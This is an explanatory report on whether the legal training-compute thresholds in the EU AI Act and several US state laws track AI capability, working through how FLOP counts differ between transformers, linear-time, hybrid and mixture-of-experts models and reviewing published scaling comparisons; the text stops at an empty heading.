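# Do training-compute thresholds track AI capability when architectures scale differently?

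## What compute thresholds are and why laws count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set by law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence model takes on extra duties or the law presumes the model to be powerful until the developer proves otherwise. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying or adding two fractional numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A single recent AI chip, running at a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, would take over three hundred years to perform that many operations, and ten thousand of them would take just under twelve days.

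Lawmakers count training operations because they want to single out highly capable models, and capability itself is much harder to measure. This works only if models trained with the same number of operations are about equally capable. That was a reasonable assumption while nearly all large language models shared one basic design. But some models now use designs in which the computation they require grows differently with the length of the text, and these may gain a different amount of capability from the same number of operations.

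### What happens in a training run

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During a training run, the model processes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens it processes as one sequence is its context length. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first stage pre-training and usually follow it with shorter rounds of post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions or reason at length.

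The average error in predicting the next token is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Lower is better. Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute rises, and researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, to the curve. A simple form is

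L(C) = E + A / C^α,

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and experiments supply the values of A and α. If α were 0.05, to take a figure for illustration, ten times the operations would shrink the second term by only about 11%. Hence the habit of setting thresholds in powers of ten. The pattern holds across models from many developers: Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), point to data on 231 language models in which larger runs go with lower loss. Loss is still only a statistic about prediction. Capability, in the sense that matters to a regulator, is what a model can accomplish when somebody sets it a task.

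The standard design, or architecture, is the transformer, which uses self-attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. A sequence of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 500,000 comparisons and a sequence of 2,000 takes about two million, so the computation for self-attention grows with the square of the context length. A linear-time architecture, such as Mamba, xLSTM or linear attention, keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token, so twice the text takes twice the operations. This memory must compress the earlier text, and the model can't recover any detail lost from it, whereas a transformer can still access every earlier token in its context. Some developers therefore build hybrids, which mix linear-time layers with a few layers of self-attention.

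### The thresholds now in law

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Under the article's second paragraph, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The third paragraph requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements, but the figure in the consolidated text is still 10^25.

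The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers can contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally lacks high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof lies with the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, including the model's architecture and expected context length. Architecture can therefore serve as evidence in a dispute about a model already above the threshold, but it doesn't affect the threshold itself. To cover a capable model below the threshold, the Commission has to use its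 power of designation.

The EU uses a second, lower figure to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The Act's definition contains no number, so the European Commission set an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A system that only transcribes speech well falls outside the class even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 falls inside. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, and so unrepresentative of what the Act was meant to cover, which suggests that setting such a number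 takes a lot of judgement.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first US compute threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the same figure into law.

California came first, enacting Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definition of a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output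 and adaptable to many tasks. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate in the 2025 session, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that the run's computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Lawmakers later replaced this definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, and the new wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.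 The definition in a pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also matches California's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Act uses the same figure and unit. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of large developers.

| Instrument | Line | Operations counted | Position in October 2026 |
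|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | above 10^25 | floating-point | duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | above 10^23, with output in language, images or video | floating-point | in use, not binding on providers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point | revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point | in force |
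| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 | integer or floating-point | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American wording also covers arithmetic on whole numbers. Read literally, the European definition would not count training done that way. This makes little practical difference for now, because large training runs rely mainly on floating-point formats. It matters more that none of the definitions distinguishes between transformers and other architectures, or between training on short sequences and training on long ones.

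### Why operations, of all things

Erben and colleagues list four advantages of training compute as a regulatory measure. It tracks capability, as described by the scaling laws. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. Outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so a threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply and exempts small ones.

Early availability may be the advantage of training compute that is hardest for other measures to match. A benchmark can be run only once a model exists, whereas a company has to reserve chips for a large run well in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. The European Commission therefore expects providers to make their estimate before they start the run. The Commission also finds a single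 figure convenient. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold can cover both.

The claim that outsiders can check compute is the weaker one, at least in practice. A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run from its records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model. An inspector can also compare an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and training data, and look into large discrepancies. But Erben and colleagues concede that comprehensive verification probably has limited feasibility without new legal powers or international agreements.

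The operation count tracks cost less closely than it may appear to, because the price of an operation falls as chips improve. State legislators seem to have recognized this. New York first included a dollar figure alongside the operation count, and all three states now use a revenue test to decide which companies must meet the full requirements.

Most of these advantages would remain under a new architecture. A developer who trains a linear-time model must still book and pay for the chips beforehand, and the cloud company still has its records. But a new architecture could weaken the link between compute and capability. Erben and colleagues describe compute as hard to circumvent because using less of it constrains what a model can do, but they limit this claim to "the current training paradigm". They also list more efficient architectures among the developments that steadily lower the compute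 needed for a given level of capability.

### Three things "tracks capability" can mean

People who say that compute tracks capability may be making any of three claims, all of which later sections test. The weakest is that more compute goes with more capability. This can hold even if architectures have different scaling curves, as long as capability rises with compute for each one. A developer who trains a linear-time model with ten times the operations should get a better linear-time model, but the claim doesn't imply anything about how that model would compare with a transformer.

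A stronger claim is that a given number of operations marks a given level of capability, so that any developer who trains a model with 10^25 operations gets about the same capability. This requires the curves relating compute to capability to coincide across architectures. The gap between them is usually measured by the compute multiplier, the ratio of the training compute that two architectures need to reach the same loss or score. If the multiplier were 2 in favour of a linear-time design, a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, and match a transformer trained with 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Within a single architecture, developers also need less compute over time to reach the same capability, as they find better data and methods.

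The remaining claim is that a threshold identifies the most advanced models of the day, however capable they are. This claim can survive a multiplier if every leading developer adopts the same design, because the largest runs still produce the best models, but it can fail if only some developers switch. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace many older models soon exceed the threshold. For this reason, they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They also advised regulators to use it to identify the top ten to twenty models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

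European law leans towards defining capability by a model's rank against other models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission has stated that it does not take this to mean a fixed level. The Commission's earlier Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that these may change over time. However, recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the systemic risks they bring, which is closer to asking for a level.

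The American statutes mix relative and absolute standards in a different way. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier", which depends on how they rank against other models. But the law defines the harm it is meant to prevent in absolute terms, as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon does not become safer when better models overtake it. In their findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reprints, California's legislators accept that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

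Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on which models they want it to cover. They must lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering models at a fixed level of capability, but raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want to cover only the leading models.

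## How training operations are counted, and where context length enters

No instrument reports the total number of operations in a training run. Developers estimate it, either from the design of the model and the amount of training text or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The estimate from the design usually comes down to

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Context length appears nowhere in it. For most large models so far the omission has cost little accuracy, but the missing term is the one in which transformers and linear-time architectures differ.

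### Six operations per parameter and token

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by tables of weights, and passes a new list of the same length to the next layer. The length of this list is the model's width. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights takes about 2N operations to process a token. This processing is called the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction.

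The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. For every table it computes two more products of the same size, one to determine how the weights should change and one to carry the error back to the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and both passes together take 6N. Erben and colleagues point out that if a developer freezes some of the weights during a later stage of training, the program doesn't have to calculate changes to them, so each frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six.

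Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate to relate loss to compute, and later work on scaling laws has commonly adopted it. They left out normalisation and other minor steps, which add very little compute. They also left out the part of self-attention that depends on context length, and gave a condition for when this term can safely be ignored.

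### The attention term

Some of the arithmetic in self-attention involves no weights, because it combines tokens with other tokens. For each pair, a layer computes a relevance score by multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the lists are as long as the model is wide, this takes about 2 × width operations. The layer then multiplies the earlier token's content by the score and adds it to a running total, which takes another 2 × width. The backward pass again doubles this, so each pair costs about 12 × width operations per layer. For one token, the cost over the whole model is

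attention term = 12 × layers × width × number of tokens compared.

*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), which counts a transformer's operations one by one, assumes that self-attention compares each token with every token in the context. This gives an attention term of 12 × layers × width × context length per token. But self-attention needs only the earlier tokens, on average half the context length, so the term halves to 6 × layers × width × context length, which matches the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Either count can be right, depending on the software. A program that computes every pair and then discards those with later tokens performs the full number of operations, while one that skips them performs about half. The figures below use the halved term unless otherwise noted.

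In a transformer of the usual proportions, N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the halved term by 6N then gives a simple ratio:

attention term / 6N ≈ context length / (12 × width).

The condition that Kaplan and colleagues set follows from this. The term is small when the width is well above one twelfth of the context length. They trained mostly on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and at that length a model 1,600 wide has a ratio of about 5%. Since then contexts have grown much faster than widths. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is 16,384 wide, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which is about ten times the width of the earlier model. Its longest training sequences are 131,072 tokens, 128 times the earlier length.

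### How other designs change the count

A linear-time architecture has no pairs to count, only its fixed-size memory to update. In the simplest form of linear attention, this memory is a table S in each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer). For token number i the head computes three short lists, q, k and v, and then performs two steps:

S(i) = S(i−1) + v(i) × k(i)ᵀ

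output(i) = S(i) × q(i)

The upper line writes the token into the table, and the lower line reads from it. Both steps take the same number of operations at the hundred-thousandth token as at the tenth.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact count for xLSTM, whose memory works similarly. With a memory table of a by b numbers, a head performs 6ab + 7a + b + 12 operations per token in the forward pass, regardless of sequence length. Developers use a slightly different procedure in training, because chips process tokens inefficiently one at a time. They cut the text into chunks, 64 tokens long in this case, let the tokens inside a chunk interact directly, and pass the memory table from one chunk to the next. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of chunks but does not change the number of operations in each.

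The fixed number of operations per token that linear attention requires is also small. According to the formulas in *MiniMax-01* (2025), the version used by the Chinese company MiniMax, called "lightning attention", adds a fraction of 1/(2 × heads) to the operations that involve weights, which is under 1% for a model with 64 heads. Gelada, Buckman and colleagues made a similar comparison for a small model of 124 million parameters in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025). With ordinary self-attention, the model performs eight operations on weights for every one on context at 1,024 tokens, equal numbers at 8,192 tokens, and 125 operations on context for every one on weights at a million tokens. With linear attention, it performs 30 operations on weights for every one on context at every length.

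MiniMax's hybrid model kept ordinary self-attention in one layer out of eight, which cuts the attention term to an eighth. The compute for such a model still grows with the square of the context length, but the context must be eight times as long for the attention term to reach the same share of the total.

Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens each token can use. In its simplest variant, the sliding window, each token is compared only with the most recent ones, say the last 8,192. The attention term then stops growing once the context is much longer than the window. Other variants select the tokens that look most relevant, and a full count has to include the operations used to select them. If the model must roughly score every earlier token first, a small quadratic term remains.

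Mixture-of-experts models need a correction to N instead. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Weights that a token doesn't pass through add no operations, so Erben and colleagues advise developers to count only the active parameters. The model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which is also a hybrid, has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion for each token. If a developer trained a model with these parameter counts on 15 trillion tokens, counting only active parameters would give 4.1 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold of 10^25. Counting all parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold.

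### One model, several totals

A model shaped like the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 shows how much context length can matter. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Llama 3's training data came to about 15 trillion tokens, as *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports. The short formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24,

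comfortably below the European threshold.

If the developer trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens throughout, the halved attention term would be 6 × 80 × 8,192 × 131,072, or about 5.2 × 10^11 operations per token, compared with 4.2 × 10^11 for the weights. Over 15 trillion tokens, attention would add 7.7 × 10^24 operations, raising the total to 1.4 × 10^25. With the full attention term, the total would be 2.2 × 10^25. A linear-time model with the same N and D would use about 6.3 × 10^24 operations at any sequence length.

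| Architecture, with N = 70 billion and D = 15 trillion | Context length in training | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8,192 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Transformer | 131,072 for 5% of tokens, 8,192 for the rest | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Transformer | 131,072 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Transformer with a sliding window of 8,192 | 131,072 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Hybrid with self-attention in one layer of eight | 131,072 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
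| Linear-time | any | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Only the transformer that trains on long sequences throughout crosses the threshold, and developers have had good reason not to train that way. Gelada and colleagues note that developers train transformers mostly at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and leave longer sequences to a late stage, if they use them at all. According to a summary in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), Meta raised the context of Llama 3 from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, over about 800 billion tokens, or about 5% of the training data. The second row of the table is therefore the realistic case, though it is a slight overestimate because it puts all of that 5% at the maximum length. Its total is 13% above the short formula's.

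Erben and colleagues made the same comparison for the 405-billion-parameter model, also with 5% of training on sequences of 131,072 tokens. The short formula, 6ND, gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and their detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. Using the halved attention term gives 4.1 × 10^25, close to their result, while the full term gives nearly 4.4 × 10^25. They conclude that 6ND is good enough in most cases. The gap is smaller than for the 70-billion-parameter shape because the larger model is twice as wide. Context length distorts the count most in narrow models, which tend to be smaller.

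The conclusion holds if developers keep long sequences to a small part of training. For the 70-billion-parameter shape, about 44% of the tokens would have to be at the maximum length for the transformer to cross 10^25 operations. That is a far larger share than Llama 3 used, but it would not be absurd for a model meant to work through whole code repositories. With the full attention term, 19% would be enough.

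If all sequences are 131,072 tokens long, a transformer of this shape can train on 10.7 trillion tokens before it reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations, while a linear-time model of the same size can train on about 23.6 trillion.

### Counting from the chips

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Peak speed is the operations per second the manufacturer quotes for the number format in use. Utilisation is the fraction of this speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 20% to 60%, because chips have to wait for data and for each other.

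The European Commission gives an example in the annex to its guidelines. A developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The total depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 20% it would be 2.6 × 10^23, and at 60% it would be 7.9 × 10^23.

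A hardware count includes the attention term even when a formula omits it, so it should be fair to every architecture. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. However, it can't distinguish between different uses of a chip. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again during the backward pass, and the Commission lets them exclude this repeated work from their count. If a developer recomputed the entire forward pass, the chips would perform 8N operations per token instead of 6N, and a raw hardware count would be a third too high.

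Engineers commonly measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. If they take 6N as the operations per token, the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time all cancel out of the hardware formula, leaving 6ND. The two methods then agree exactly, and both omit the attention term. A hardware count is an independent check only when the utilisation comes from measurements of the chips themselves.

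Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A 13% error from context length is therefore well within the ordinary disagreement between methods, but the doubling in the extreme case is not. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one.

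But their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. This inconsistency could change the outcome of a close case. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

They also propose that providers count all computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning alone would miss more than 99% of the computation. Techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total would not need detailed tracking unless the regulator asked for it. Computation inherited from another model needs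 separate rules.

### What the European guidelines ask for

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are looser than this proposal. Providers may use any method to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. They should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including generating synthetic training data that isn't public, even samples they later discard, which Erben and colleagues would mostly leave out.

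For estimates based on the architecture, the annex gives a general rule and a shortcut. The general rule is to multiply the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass, forward and backward. A proper count includes the attention term, and the rule works for linear-time models, hybrids and mixtures of experts. The shortcut is the 6ND formula, which the annex writes with P instead of N for the number of parameters. It has no term for context length, and the Commission offers it only for "some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture", which excludes mixtures of experts.

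Under a footnote, a model counts as "large" if it has far more parameters than one twelfth of its context length in tokens, which is meant to ensure that the context-dependent operations are negligible. This looks like a slip, because the Commission refers to Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, and their condition compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900. The 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, so it fails the original condition at that length. It passes the Commission's version by a factor of more than six million, and any other language model of practical interest would also pass. Read literally, the footnote lets a provider call the attention term negligible even when it makes up more than half of the operations.

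The 30% margin provides a safeguard, since a provider who reported 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.4 × 10^25 would be far outside it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the attention term exceeds 30% of 6ND once the average context length passes about 32,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues advise developers to switch to a more detailed formula when training mainly on sequences of over 100,000 tokens. That is rather late for a model of this width, because the attention term is by then nearly as large as the rest of the count. The Commission has undertaken to review its guidelines when technological developments make this necessary, and correcting the footnote would be an easy first step.

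### Low precision and the lack of a standard

An operation on 8-bit numbers takes less energy and time than one on 32-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The European Commission nevertheless counts all operations equally, regardless of precision, and Erben and colleagues agree with this approach. They report that a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit precision. Counting operations equally therefore tracks capability more closely than measuring energy or chip time would.

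Erben and colleagues depart from this principle in one example, BitNet, a type of model that restricts weights to a single bit so that additions can replace most multiplications. They suggest that the operation count for such a model could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this would reduce the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues derived the figure of 0.16 from energy use. They divided the energy of one multiplication and one addition in 16-bit arithmetic, 7.66 picojoules, by the 0.20 picojoules that BitNet needs, then divided the six in 6ND by the result, 38.3. They describe the new formula as an estimate of inference compute, the computation for running a finished model, although 6ND estimates training compute. Additions still count as operations, so removing every multiplication would cut the count by about half, to roughly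 3ND. Erben and colleagues themselves recommend counting the operations a one-bit model performs, which would give a modest reduction, far smaller than 38-fold.

The authors acknowledge that there is no standardised way to measure training compute across architectures and training methods. They also warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that keep the official count low.

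Researchers who compare architectures face the same difficulty. Beck and colleagues reject 6ND because it omits the difference they want to study, and instead count each architecture's operations in detail. They use the halved attention term, whereas *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* uses the full one. The choice matters most in experiments, where models are small and therefore narrow. The latter paper includes a transformer with about 900 million parameters and a context length of 8,192. Each training step takes 40 × 10^15 operations by the paper's own count, about 31 × 10^15 with the halved attention term, and 21 × 10^15 by the 6ND formula. A linear-time model of the same size would need little more than 21 × 10^15 by any of these methods. The transformer therefore needs about the same compute per token as the linear-time model under 6ND, 1.4 times as much with the halved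 term, and 1.9 times as much with the full term.

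## How much loss each architecture buys per operation

Researchers can compare designs by counting operations the same way for each and seeing which reaches the lower loss with a given number of operations. Most comparisons published since 2025 favour linear-time models or hybrids over transformers, which typically need 1.2 to 2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At least one group found the reverse for linear attention. The largest of these comparisons used only about a fortieth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

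### The equal-compute experiment

A developer with a fixed budget of operations can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. A very small model soon stops improving, however much text it processes, while a very large one uses up the budget before it has processed enough text to adjust its parameters properly. To find the best size in between, researchers train models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows, and plot the final loss against model size. The points form a shallow U, and the lowest point of a parabola fitted to them gives the best size and the lowest loss for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this method, known as IsoFLOP, for transformers in 2022.

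Repeating the experiment at several budgets for two architectures gives two curves of lowest loss against compute. The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in loss at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute multiplier. The multiplier always looks much larger than the difference in loss because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the runs of Beck and colleagues, who compared xLSTM with transformers, doubling the compute lowered the loss by only about 3%, so a 1% lower loss is equivalent to a little over 20% more compute. A small flaw in the experiment, such as a badly chosen learning rate for one architecture, can therefore produce a sizeable multiplier by itself.

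### The xLSTM study

Beck and colleagues trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Each run took between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations, so even the largest used less than a hundredth of the European threshold. All 672 runs together took 3.2 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold.

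In one group of runs, the researchers fixed the model sizes and trained at ratios from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio close to 22 best for a transformer, but developers often go far beyond it because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In the other group, the researchers compared models trained with equal compute, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 operations. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and some of the equal-compute experiments were repeated at 2,048 and 16,384. Both architectures trained on the same filtered web text with the same optimiser and type of learning-rate schedule.

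xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. The best xLSTM for a given budget also had more parameters than the best transformer, although the two trained on a similar number of tokens.

Context length affects the best transformer much more than the best xLSTM. At a budget of 10^20 operations, the fitted curves put the best transformer at about 810 million parameters and 21 billion training tokens for sequences of 2,048 tokens, but only about 610 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens for sequences of 16,384. The best xLSTM hardly changes, going from about 1.1 billion parameters to 1.05 billion and from 16 billion training tokens to 17 billion.

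Beck and colleagues attribute the advantage to xLSTM using fewer operations for sequence mixing, the step that combines information from different tokens (self-attention in a transformer, the memory update in xLSTM). The saved operations can go toward more layers or a greater width. As evidence, the researchers point out that the best models of both kinds lie close to a single line when loss is plotted against size. A well-trained xLSTM thus has about the same loss as a well-trained transformer of the same size, but takes fewer operations to train.

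The study doesn't report a compute multiplier, but the shared line allows a rough estimate. If the best models of equal size have about equal loss, the multiplier is the ratio of their training compute. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the fits give 1.78 × 10^20 operations for the transformer and 8.97 × 10^19 for xLSTM, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio is 2.1 at 400 million parameters and 1.9 at 2 billion, which is about as far as the equal-compute runs go.

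This ratio of 2.0 has two parts. The transformer needs about 1.43 times as many operations per token, and its best training run uses 1.39 times as many tokens. Cheaper sequence mixing directly explains only the first part. The difference is clearer with short sequences:

| Sequence length, models of 1 billion parameters | Operations per token, transformer ÷ xLSTM | Training tokens, transformer ÷ xLSTM | Multiplier |
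|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.8 |
| 8,192 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 2.0 |
| 16,384 | 1.90 | 1.36 | 2.6 |

At 2,048 tokens, sequence mixing takes little compute in either architecture, so nearly all of xLSTM's apparent advantage comes from needing less text. Either xLSTM learns more from each token, or the shared line that Beck and colleagues demonstrated at 8,192 tokens does not quite hold at 2,048. The multipliers for 2,048 and 16,384 tokens are therefore less certain than the one for 8,192.

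The multiplier also depends on the counting rule. A regulator using the short formula, 6ND, for both 1-billion-parameter models at a context length of 8,192 tokens would count only the difference in training tokens and get a multiplier of 1.4. The multiplier of 2.0 uses the halved attention term, and the full term would raise it to about 2.5.

There are good reasons to be cautious about a factor of two. The study measures loss but doesn't test what the models can do. Its transformers are dense and use full self-attention in every layer, whereas many developers now use sliding windows or other methods to reduce the compute attention needs, so xLSTM would probably save less compute relative to a more modern transformer. Three of the five authors are affiliated with NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the training recipe comes from an earlier xLSTM model. The researchers checked their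 transformers against an independent study by Porian and colleagues and found that the best model size grew with compute at almost the same rate. This supports the method but doesn't prove that the transformers reached their lowest possible loss.

Losses at different context lengths are also not comparable. Each sequence contains several documents, and longer sequences have room for longer documents, which changes the mix of text. xLSTM beat the transformer at 16,384 tokens, but the losses don't show whether either architecture benefited from the longer context.

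Earlier studies had been less favourable to purely linear-time models. According to Beck and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen et al., 2024) found that such models performed on a par with transformers, and *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli et al., 2024) found that hybrids could improve on transformers.

### Hybrids and better memory updates

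Later work on hybrids has also improved their linear-time layers. The simplest linear attention only ever adds to its memory table, so old and new entries gradually interfere with each other. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used successor, removes some of the old content first. In the version used by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, the update for token number i is

S(i) = α × S(i−1) × (I − 2β × k(i) × k(i)ᵀ) + v(i) × k(i)ᵀ,

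where I is the identity matrix and the model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, afresh for each token. The factor α makes the whole table fade. The part in brackets changes only what the table holds under the key k(i): it erases that content when β is one half and reverses its sign when β approaches one. The last term then writes in the new token. All this still takes a fixed number of operations per token.

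*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, a variant in which each channel of the memory fades at its own rate. Its hybrid models use three of these layers for every layer of self-attention. The scaling experiment used five mixture-of-experts models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, trained on 39 to 128 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The team tuned the training settings for the pure self-attention models and reused them for the hybrids, a choice that should, if anything, have favoured self-attention. The hybrids still needed less compute to reach the same loss.

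A side experiment at the smallest of these sizes gives an idea of how much less. The team trained several versions on equal budgets and reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Training perplexity was 9.45 with self-attention in every layer and 9.23 for the hybrid with a 3:1 ratio, equivalent to losses of 2.246 and 2.222. At the rate loss fell in the xLSTM study, this difference of about 1% corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 1.2.

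Increasing the share of linear-time layers helped only up to a point. A hybrid with a 15:1 ratio of linear-time to self-attention layers still had better training perplexity than self-attention alone, but its perplexity on a separate set of high-quality text was slightly worse, at 5.82 compared with 5.77. The hybrid with a 3:1 ratio scored 5.65 on the same text.

Other groups arrived at similar ratios. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer to balance quality and memory, based on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring-linear models, fits curves of loss against operations for several ratios and finds that hybrids consistently reach lower loss than pure self-attention. A ratio of seven to one did well at the larger compute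 budgets, and the developers used it for the larger of their two models.

### Olmo Hybrid

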